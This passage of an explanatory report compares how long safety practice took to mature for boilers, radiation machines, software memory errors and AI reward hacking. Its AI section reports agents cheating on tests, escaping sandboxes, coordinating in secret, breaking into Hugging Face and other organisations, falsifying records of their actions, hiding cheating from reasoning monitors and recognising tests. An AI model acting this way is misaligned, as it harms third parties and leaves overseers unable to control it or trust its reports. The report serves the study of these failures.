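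In March 1986 AECL told the Tyler clinic that it knew of no other overdoses and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. The next overdose came four days later. Fritz Hager, the clinic's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them to type faster.

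AECL first wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the danger. After the last accident, the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The repair plan of July 1987 finally added hardware that could shut off the beam and check the turntable independently of the software.

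For this machine, the lag from the first overdose to an effective measure was therefore about two years. It could have been shorter, because a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, and Canadian regulators requested an interlock of this kind that November. Such an interlock would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose. The other clinics had trouble seeing the pattern because hospitals had no legal duty to report such injuries until Congress changed the law in 1990. A government study found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that medical devices caused in hospitals.

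### Why software is harder than boilers

A boiler maker who doubts a calculation can use thicker iron. Programmers have no equivalent, because one wrong character can make a program do something entirely different.

Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not because it wears out. Engineers protect against worn parts by fitting spares, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. In June 1996 Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. A number had grown too large for the space allotted to it in the software, and both the main guidance computer and its backup shut down. The code came from the Ariane 4, whose flight path had never produced a number that large.

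Some designers tried to avoid shared mistakes by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the majority decide. If each of three versions independently failed on one input in 1,000, the majority would be wrong on about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 inputs in a million

In 1986, John Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than the assumption predicts, partly because different programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Redundancy can also cause new problems. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a NASA experimental aircraft in which every software problem found in flight tests came from the code that managed the duplicate systems.

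Leveson told MIT News in 2012 that engineers could test simpler electromechanical systems exhaustively and remove their design errors before use, but could no longer do so for systems containing much software. A program that takes just two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Many programs also depend on the order and timing of events, as the Therac-25's did.

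Testing also cannot show that a failure is rare enough. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, which is 114,000 years. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, acknowledges in its *Introduction to DO-178C* that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

Mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but it shows only that a program matches its specification. In most software accidents, the specification was wrong or omitted a situation that later arose. Software does have a large advantage over boilers, because once somebody has corrected a fault, the manufacturer can copy the correction to every machine at very little cost.

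### What had changed after thirty years

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reviewed progress since the accidents and found little. Designers were still replacing hardware safety devices with software and assuming that reused code was safe. Companies still calculated tiny probabilities of failure and often believed them even after an accident proved them wrong. Investigators still blamed operators. Machines now recorded their operation in detail, but engineers struggled to find early signs of danger in so much data. Leveson called the FDA's eventual response to the Therac-25 impressive but its later regulation of medical software weak.

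She contrasted this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963. The programme bases decisions on verifiable evidence and does not accept predicted probabilities. The navy had previously lost a submarine every three years on average, but it had lost none certified under the programme. However, submarine hulls are much easier to inspect than software.

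Her review shows that bad practices continued, but not that patients were in as much danger as before. Radiation overdoses still occurred, but she gives no rate per treatment. Hospitals were using far more computer-controlled equipment by 2017, so the number of accidents could have risen even if each treatment had become safer.

Standards for medical software came slowly.

| Later milestone | Date | Years from 1985 |
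|---|---|---|
| Hardware protection added to the Therac-25 | 1987 | 2 |
| American hospitals must report serious device injuries | 1990 | 5 |
| International standard for programmable medical equipment | 1996 | 11 |
| International standard for developing medical software | 2006 | 21 |

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s *Medical device software* (2015) lists the 1996 standard among its references. IEC 62304, the software standard that the IEC published in 2006, covers both development and maintenance. It has had one substantial amendment, in 2015. A second edition is still only planned, according to the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy.

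The starting date of 1985 may be too late. In 1979, American medical physicists set up a group on the problems of computers in radiation therapy, so some informed people were already concerned.

### The good record of aircraft software

Airliners are the best evidence that software can control a dangerous machine safely. RTCA, an aviation standards body, wrote the first American standard for airborne software, which its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates to 1981. The Airbus A320, the first airliner with fully computerised flight controls, entered service seven years later. RTCA issued new versions of the standard in 1985, 1992 and 2011. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard, which is not itself law, as one acceptable way to satisfy the regulations.

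Because nobody can calculate how often a design error will cause a failure, the standard specifies how people must develop and check the software. The checks get stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. For the most critical code, engineers must trace every requirement to the code and the tests. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with ten yes-or-no conditions, this can take as few as 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

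In October 2018 Dewi Daniels, a software safety consultant, wrote to a mailing list that more than 25,000 certified jet airliners were in service and that no software fault had caused the loss of an aircraft on a passenger flight. Martyn (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, replied that avionics companies have unusually strong economic reasons to meet and exceed the standards, so other industries might not do as well.

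Three days later a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A second crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. In both cases, software relying on a false reading from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's specification was dangerous, but the software followed it, so Daniels's claim may still be true if "fault" means only a coding error. Even if we blame software for both crashes, it has caused only a small share of airline deaths since the 1980s.

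It is uncertain how much of this record is due to the standard. Experienced companies and cautious designs with independent backups probably deserve some of the credit. Andy German, an engineer, compared code from the two strictest levels and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies, so the extra work at the highest level may add less than people assume. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, considers several explanations for the standard's apparent success and warns that aircraft systems are becoming more closely connected and harder to certify.

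The standard took 11 years to reach its 1992 form, and the next version came 19 years later, in 2011. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012) shows that the committee had planned to finish that version in 2008. Aviation already had inspectors and accident investigators, a system that had taken half a century to build. A new software industry would have to build one too.

### A hazard with an opponent

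The editing fault at Tyler required an unusual sequence of keystrokes, and the clinic had treated more than 500 patients before the fault hurt anyone. Someone who knew of the fault and wanted to hurt patients could have triggered it every time. Computer security differs from ordinary software safety because an attacker looks for the rare conditions that testers missed and creates them.

Memory errors are the classic example. Programs in the languages C and C++ can write to the computer's memory without checking that the data fits. If a program reserves 512 bytes for a message and copies in 536, the extra 24 overwrite whatever is stored after the reserved space. That may include the address of the instruction the computer will run next, which can let the sender of the message take control.

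James Anderson described this kind of attack in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A remedy already existed. In the early 1960s, Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, had worked on a system that checked every access to a list of data. He later recalled that customers had asked not to be given an option to turn the checks off. The designers of C left such checks out, which made programs faster.

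On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread partly by sending 536 bytes to a common service that had reserved space for only 512. The worm was not designed to destroy anything, but it slowed or disabled perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Within weeks the US government had set up a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such attacks. The danger of memory errors therefore became evident between 1972 and 1988.

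Programmers then developed defences that made the errors harder to exploit but left them in the code.

| Defence | Early version | How attackers got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to run instructions stored in data areas | 1997 | Reuse instructions already in the program |
| Place a secret value beside the return address and check it | 1998 | Read the secret first, or overwrite something else |
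| Put programs at random places in memory | 2001 | Make the program reveal an address |

Windows had all of these by 2007, and they made many attacks harder. But Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were still memory errors. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used such an error to spread through computers that had not installed a fix released two months earlier. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

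Safety practice for a hazard like this may never mature as it did for boilers. A good boiler test remains useful for decades because steam does not adapt to it, but an attacker can study a security test and choose a method it does not cover. Even publishing a correction can help attackers, because it shows them where to look on machines that have not installed it. The rate of harm may stay low for years and then jump when somebody finds a new method, so a quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than it is for boilers. The same difficulty would arise with an AI model that could recognise a safety test and behave differently during it.

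People can still eliminate a whole class of errors, even if attackers then turn to another. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors automatically, either by rejecting unsafe code before it runs or by checking each memory access. Google began writing much of the new code for its Android phone system in such languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The number found each year fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Google didn't have to rewrite most of the old code, because flaws are concentrated in new code and programmers gradually find and fix those in the old.

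Google also estimated in 2025 that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as its C and C++ code. That comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, since researchers have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. The fall in Android's total is harder to dismiss. It began about 47 years after Anderson's report and 31 years after the Morris worm.

Elsewhere the change is far from complete, and operating systems, browsers and industrial equipment still contain enormous amounts of C and C++. In December 2025 the maintainers of Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, decided that Rust was no longer an experiment, but nearly all of Linux is still in C. American security agencies had asked software makers to publish plans by 1 January 2026 for dealing with memory errors in existing products, but the request was voluntary. The European Union's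 Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is binding, but it does not require a memory-safe language. It requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are using, starting in September 2026, and to meet most of its other security requirements from December 2027.

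## AI models: warnings and responses from 2016 to 2026

Sixteen years before the Morris worm exploited a memory error, programmers knew how such errors could let an attacker take over a computer. In 2016, AI researchers described and demonstrated reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its task in a way its developers did not intend. Ten years later, in July 2026, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a test broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause. AI has many other hazards, but reward hacking is plainly a failure of alignment and has the clearest dates.

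### Ten years of work on reward hacking

When developers train an AI system by trial and error, a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. Among other remedies, they suggested planting weaknesses as tripwires that would alert staff when a system tried to exploit one.

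That December OpenAI published a real case. It had trained a system to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, while it caught fire and rammed other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. (Researchers had met isolated cases since at least the 1990s, so a stricter count could start earlier.)

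The first widely used remedy was to let people judge the results. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. They then trained a second model, a reward model, to predict the answers:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^(r(A)) ÷ (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives a clip. If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. This method let developers train systems towards goals that nobody could write as a formula, and it later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. But a simulated robot hand trained this way learned to place itself between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

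Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this weakness in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When a smaller one picked the best of many answers, the true score followed roughly

true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the system's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The true score rises until d = α/2β and then falls, even though the imitation's score keeps rising. So a reward model can be a good guide at first and a bad one under heavy pressure.

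From 2024, developers relied more on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. This avoids human judges' mistakes, but it rewards any way of passing. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks.

Models of this kind write out their reasoning as they work, called a chain of thought, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that this monitoring worked well until the company also penalised the model for the thoughts the monitor caught. The model then kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought. That November, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaved in other situations, and sabotaged safety-research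 code in about 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, though not the cheating.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has found, most of which were simple shortcuts such as looking up an answer. But better models find more complicated hacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, monitored models for cheating on its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, but it did no damage.

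Two warnings in early 2026 were more specific. Anthropic reported in April that its Claude Mythos Preview model sometimes took worrying steps to get round obstacles. METR studied the agents (models that work through a task by themselves, using software tools) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that such agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing.

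### The Hugging Face intrusion

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI uses it to measure how well its models can hack, and switches off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. The agents work in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, and OpenAI intended them to have no contact with the internet or with one another. Between May and July 2026, agents reached the internet and made contact with one another, first in training and then in testing.

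| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an OpenAI team notices some of the activity at about this time | 14 |
| 27 June | Security staff trace odd network traffic to an ExploitGym test and let it continue | 46 |
| 5 July | After a service crashes, OpenAI opens a security incident | 54 |
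| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume | 56 |
| 10 July | Agents find working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and the intrusion begins | 59 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity | 68 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the intrusion | 70 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | 106 |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed, cut off the intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe.

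OpenAI was quick to disclose its role, doing so two days after the alert of 19 July. But detection was slow, coming 68 days after the first message and about eight weeks after staff first saw something wrong.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the intrusion a "warning shot". It fits the definition because it alarmed people and did limited damage. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning before something worse.

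### Why nobody connected the early signs

Different people saw different parts of the evidence. The team that noticed the messages and the internet access in late May did not handle security incidents. On 27 June the on-call staff learned that agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. Eight days later, the leaders responding to the crash did not know the board existed.

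Those leaders did find an unauthorised account and other changes that pointed to a serious compromise. They treated it as a security fault, so they took the affected service offline, revoked the credentials, closed the known gaps and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps were good practice for an ordinary break-in but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for a way out. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

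OpenAI blames weak procedures for part of this. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a model's misbehaviour, who has to respond and who can stop a run. Familiarity probably mattered too, because cheating was so common in training that another example may not have looked like an emergency.

OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has studied the incident and improved its monitoring since then. In a later experiment, the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its public products cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company had reasons to leave safeguards off when measuring hacking ability, but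 doing so left it almost entirely dependent on the sandbox.

Another sign appeared outside the company in June. OpenAI agents were posting on a German wiki, and some of the posts discussed how to get round restrictions, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. On 19 June one agent wrote that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* says OpenAI kept quiet about this while it dealt with the Hugging Face case, and is now drafting rules for disclosing such behaviour.

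### What the agents were after

ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules.

Their training had probably encouraged this. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings when the proper tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI discovered this trend only when it reviewed the records after the incident.

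OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical but took part anyway. OpenAI found a few that refused.

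The investigators differ slightly from OpenAI on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online. METR found that within hours the agents could already produce the correct answer to any task. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack could not have improved their scores. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but they call for different precautions, because hiding the answers would hinder agents trying to copy them but do little to stop agents trying to learn how they are scored.

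Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the alterations were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The altered records could still have misled a person relying on them.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI models that they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential details, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without saying so. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training or how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the history of missed signs comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

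### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It began telling the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

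The first search missed the earliest known break-in in either company's records, which happened in January 2026. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, and disclosed it in September after a further search of about 481 million transcripts.

In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

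In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything around them was simulated. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Six weeks later it withdrew much of this assessment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with increasingly clear evidence that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model carried on in most of its reruns, suggesting that its earlier restraint had been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified finishing the task, and had been reckless about the possible harm. Its checks before release had not revealed how serious this problem was.

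On 4 August AISI reported a similar incident in its own testing, though this time the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Callahan's *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* reports that the model created false identities to try to get harmful code into a real project, one of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it resumed most testing about two months later, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

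### Better behaviour, or better behaviour in tests?

Newer Claude models did much better. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A separate test measured how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rate as 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released months later, in November.

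Monitoring is difficult because the model may know when it is being watched. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

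As a rough calculation, suppose the 96% applied to both AISI's and Anthropic's tests, although the tests differed. Only 40 of 1,000 scenarios would then show how the model acts when it does not suspect a test. At a violation rate of 3.1%, those 40 would contain one or two violations, too few to rule out a true rate three times as high.

However, a model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Mythos 5 behaved worst while insisting that nothing around it was real, and in Anthropic's simulated copy the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was artificial. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks it is in a hacking game, and better if it thinks someone is checking its alignment. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is evidence of improvement, but nobody can say how much of it would carry over to ordinary use.

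Records of ordinary use would be stronger evidence. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If developers measured this rate in the same way for every model and published it, outsiders could track it over time.

### Laws, bills and a letter

The main laws came before the incidents. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, require developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Act's preamble mentions losing control of a model that does not follow human intentions. In California, the governor vetoed a strict bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

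| Date | Response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | In force |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Presidential order on testing new models | Voluntary |
| 28 July 2026 | Letter from AI company employees | A request |
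| August 2026 | Sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite AISI's incident | Not passed |
| October 2026 | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft federal bill | Not passed |

These laws fitted the July intrusion poorly. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes a former AISI adviser who complained that most regulation does not cover models that companies use only internally. The main model in the intrusion was such a model. SB 53 does cover some internal risks, but it treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, which did not happen in this case. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to escape controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires signs of a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report.

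The federal government had mostly relied on persuasion. The June 2026 order invited companies to let officials test new models 30 days before release and said it did not create a licensing system. Later that week, though, officials imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls lasted two weeks.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI had already paused some training, a limited form of pacing, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

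Congress had several bills before it but had passed none by early December. The draft bill Anthropic had been circulating would have let the government block a model only if it could show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). State officials used their existing powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, about five weeks after the disclosure.

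### Which milestones AI has reached

The evident date for reward hacking falls between 2016, when the first demonstration was published, and 2026, when the first known break-ins happened. Nobody was injured in the break-ins, so the later date depends on whether they count as serious harm. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that rewarding approval from users had helped to make one version of ChatGPT too eager to please, and several families have since sued the company over suicides. If courts find that this eagerness contributed to a death, the first serious harm came before 2026 and the range should end earlier.

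| Later milestone | Date | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First binding rule (European Union) | 2024 | 8 |
| First binding rule in an American state (California) | 2025 | 9 |
| First binding federal rule in the United States | Not reached | More than 10 |
| First effective measure | Possibly 2026, but unproven | 10 |
| Mature practice | Not reached | More than 10 |

The first binding rule came before the first known break-in, just as the rules on recombinant DNA came before any outbreak. The first effective measure is uncertain because a measure must lower the rate of harm to meet that milestone, and the best evidence shows only a lower rate of bad behaviour in tests.

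Mature safety practice is further off. Each company still writes its own design rules. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also adding tripwires to its research systems, ten years after Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested something similar. Independent inspection happens mostly at the companies' invitation. Anthropic has given METR eight weeks and much wider access than OpenAI did, including access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

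Routine investigation of failures has barely started. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for outsiders to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's fix would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. No AI company has to allow one, whereas an American airline cannot refuse an NTSB investigation after a crash.

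Wray (2026) notes in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* that Stanford's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents of all kinds in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Nobody knows the rate of harm per use, so the higher count doesn't show that each use became riskier.

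## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Ten years after the first published demonstration of reward hacking, AI has binding rules in some places but no mature safety practice. Whether that is slow depends on the comparison. The table below lists the seven histories in order of first warning, with nine rows because two of the histories covered two hazards each. The numbers in brackets are years from the evident date, and where that date is a range, the lag is usually a range too.

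| Hazard | Evident date | First binding rule | First effective measure | Mature practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | 1816 | 1826 (10) | 1852 (36) | 1915–1919 (99–103) |
| X-rays and radium | 1896–1904 | 1941 (37–45) | 1921 (17–25) | About 1977 (73–81) |
| Aviation | 1908 | 1911 (3) | Unknown | About 1976 (68) |
| Medicines | 1937 | 1938 (1) | 1938, arguably (1) | About 1970 (33) |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971; no known harm | 1976 (5) | No harm to reduce | Early 1980s (about 10) |
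| Software: memory errors | 1972–1988 | 2024 (36–52) | 2019 (31–47) | Not reached |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974–1985 | 1975 (1) | 1987 (2–13) | 1996 (11–22) |
| Software: radiation machines | 1979–1985 | 1990 (5–11) | 1987 (2–8) | Not clearly reached |
| AI: reward hacking | 2016–2026 | 2024 (8) | Possibly 2026 (10) | Not reached |

In the table, a state law counts as a first binding rule, but the first national laws on boilers and aviation took 22 and 18 years. Oregon's ban on CFC sprays and the European AI Act came before the end of the evident range, so their lags run from the first warning alone. For memory errors, the rule is a general security law and the effective measure is Google's change of programming language for Android. Recombinant DNA counts as mature from the early 1980s, when most experiments no longer needed special rules. For CFCs, the last column gives the end of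 production in rich countries, not the recovery of the ozone layer.

### Why an average would mislead

Six of the nine hazards reached mature practice, taking from about 10 to about 100 years. The average is 51 years, using the midpoint of each range, but none of the six took between 35 and 65. Without recombinant DNA and CFCs, the two that people acted on early, the average rises to 70.

These averages leave out hazards that safety engineering has not yet caught up with. Memory errors are one example, 38 years after the Morris worm and 54 years after Anderson's report. Leaving such cases out makes the typical lag look too short, much as averaging the ages at death of the members of a school class who have died so far would underestimate how long people live.

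The lag also depends on how broadly one defines the hazard. Aviation took 68 years to mature, but within about three years of the first calls for fatigue tests, Britain had a rule that would have exposed the weakness of the Comet's cabin. AECL added hardware protection to the Therac-25 two years after the first overdose, while medical software in general still has no clear date for mature practice. Engineers can correct one fault in one product quickly once they understand it. An industry usually takes decades because it also has to train inspectors, set up investigations and change its habits.

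### Recognising the harm

Harm that is sudden and easy to count does not always bring a quick response. The elixir of 1937 killed 105 people within weeks, and Congress passed a law eight months later. Boilers also killed suddenly and in public, yet the first clearly effective measure took 36 years.

Regulators can also respond quickly to harm that develops slowly. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes three hazards that regulators acted on promptly after only four to seven cases. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused a rare cancer in some of their daughters many years later. Vinyl chloride, an ingredient of PVC plastic, caused a rare liver cancer in factory workers, and the pesticide DBCP damaged the sperm of men who worked with it. As with thalidomide and radium, the injuries were unusual enough for someone to notice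 a pattern. The speed of the response therefore seems to depend more on how distinctive an injury is than on how suddenly it appears. But prompt action came too late for people who had been exposed years before.

Understanding the physical cause of a hazard can help people act before harm appears. The chemists who warned about CFCs could predict the damage because they knew the reactions. John Snow, a London doctor, traced a hazard to its source without such knowledge. During the cholera outbreak of 1854, he found that nearly all of 83 people who had died around Golden Square had drunk from one street pump. On 7 September he recommended disabling the pump, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. Most experts then thought that cholera spread through the air, and Robert Koch announced the discovery of the bacterium 30 years later.

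The pump was an easy case because removing the handle took little effort and anyone could put it back. The outbreak was already declining, so the removal may not have saved many lives. Knowing the cause was not enough to stop memory errors. Programmers understood them and had a remedy by 1972, but it made programs slower.

Being able to measure the hazard made the biggest difference with X-rays. The international committee could not set a usable dose limit until physicists had agreed on a unit, and it set the limit six years later. But British radiologists had already reduced the danger with lead and shorter hours before the unit existed. At Washington's airport, officials had records of thousands of close encounters but did not move the helicopter route. Measurement lets people set a limit and check whether they are meeting it, but it does little if nobody has to act on the results.

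### Having a reason and the means to act

Making someone pay for failures gives that person a reason to prevent them. The Hartford company inspected boilers carefully because it would have to pay if they burst. By contrast, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918, but the industry kept growing for decades. The refusal left the loss with the workers, so neither the insurers nor the manufacturers had to make the factories safer.

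The European Environment Agency found that in virtually all the cases in its two collections, companies thought it profitable to keep using a product or process that might be harmful. Most of the damage fell on other people, and when a court did award compensation, insurance could cover much of it. Insurance can therefore lengthen a lag if the insurer only pays claims, though it can shorten one if the insurer also inspects.

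It may matter even more whether the people who can remove a hazard are also in danger from it, as the radiologists were. The biologists at Asilomar worked in the laboratories they were worried about. Dial painters, steamboat passengers and asbestos workers were in danger but had no control over the hazard. This explanation fits more of the cases in the table than the others do, but it does not account for the quick bans on CFC sprays.

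Preparing a measure in advance can shorten the time between a disaster and a law. Reform bills were already before Congress when the elixir and thalidomide disasters created support for them. But Congress took 35 years to require the locked safety valves and pressure tests that a panel in Philadelphia proposed in 1817. Sometimes one scandal is not enough to make a government act. AI Impacts lists three scandals over medical experiments on people: a New York study that injected elderly patients with cancer cells without their consent, which became public in 1964; the deliberate infection of mentally ill children with hepatitis (1971); and the Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis (1972). Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, ten years after the first scandal.

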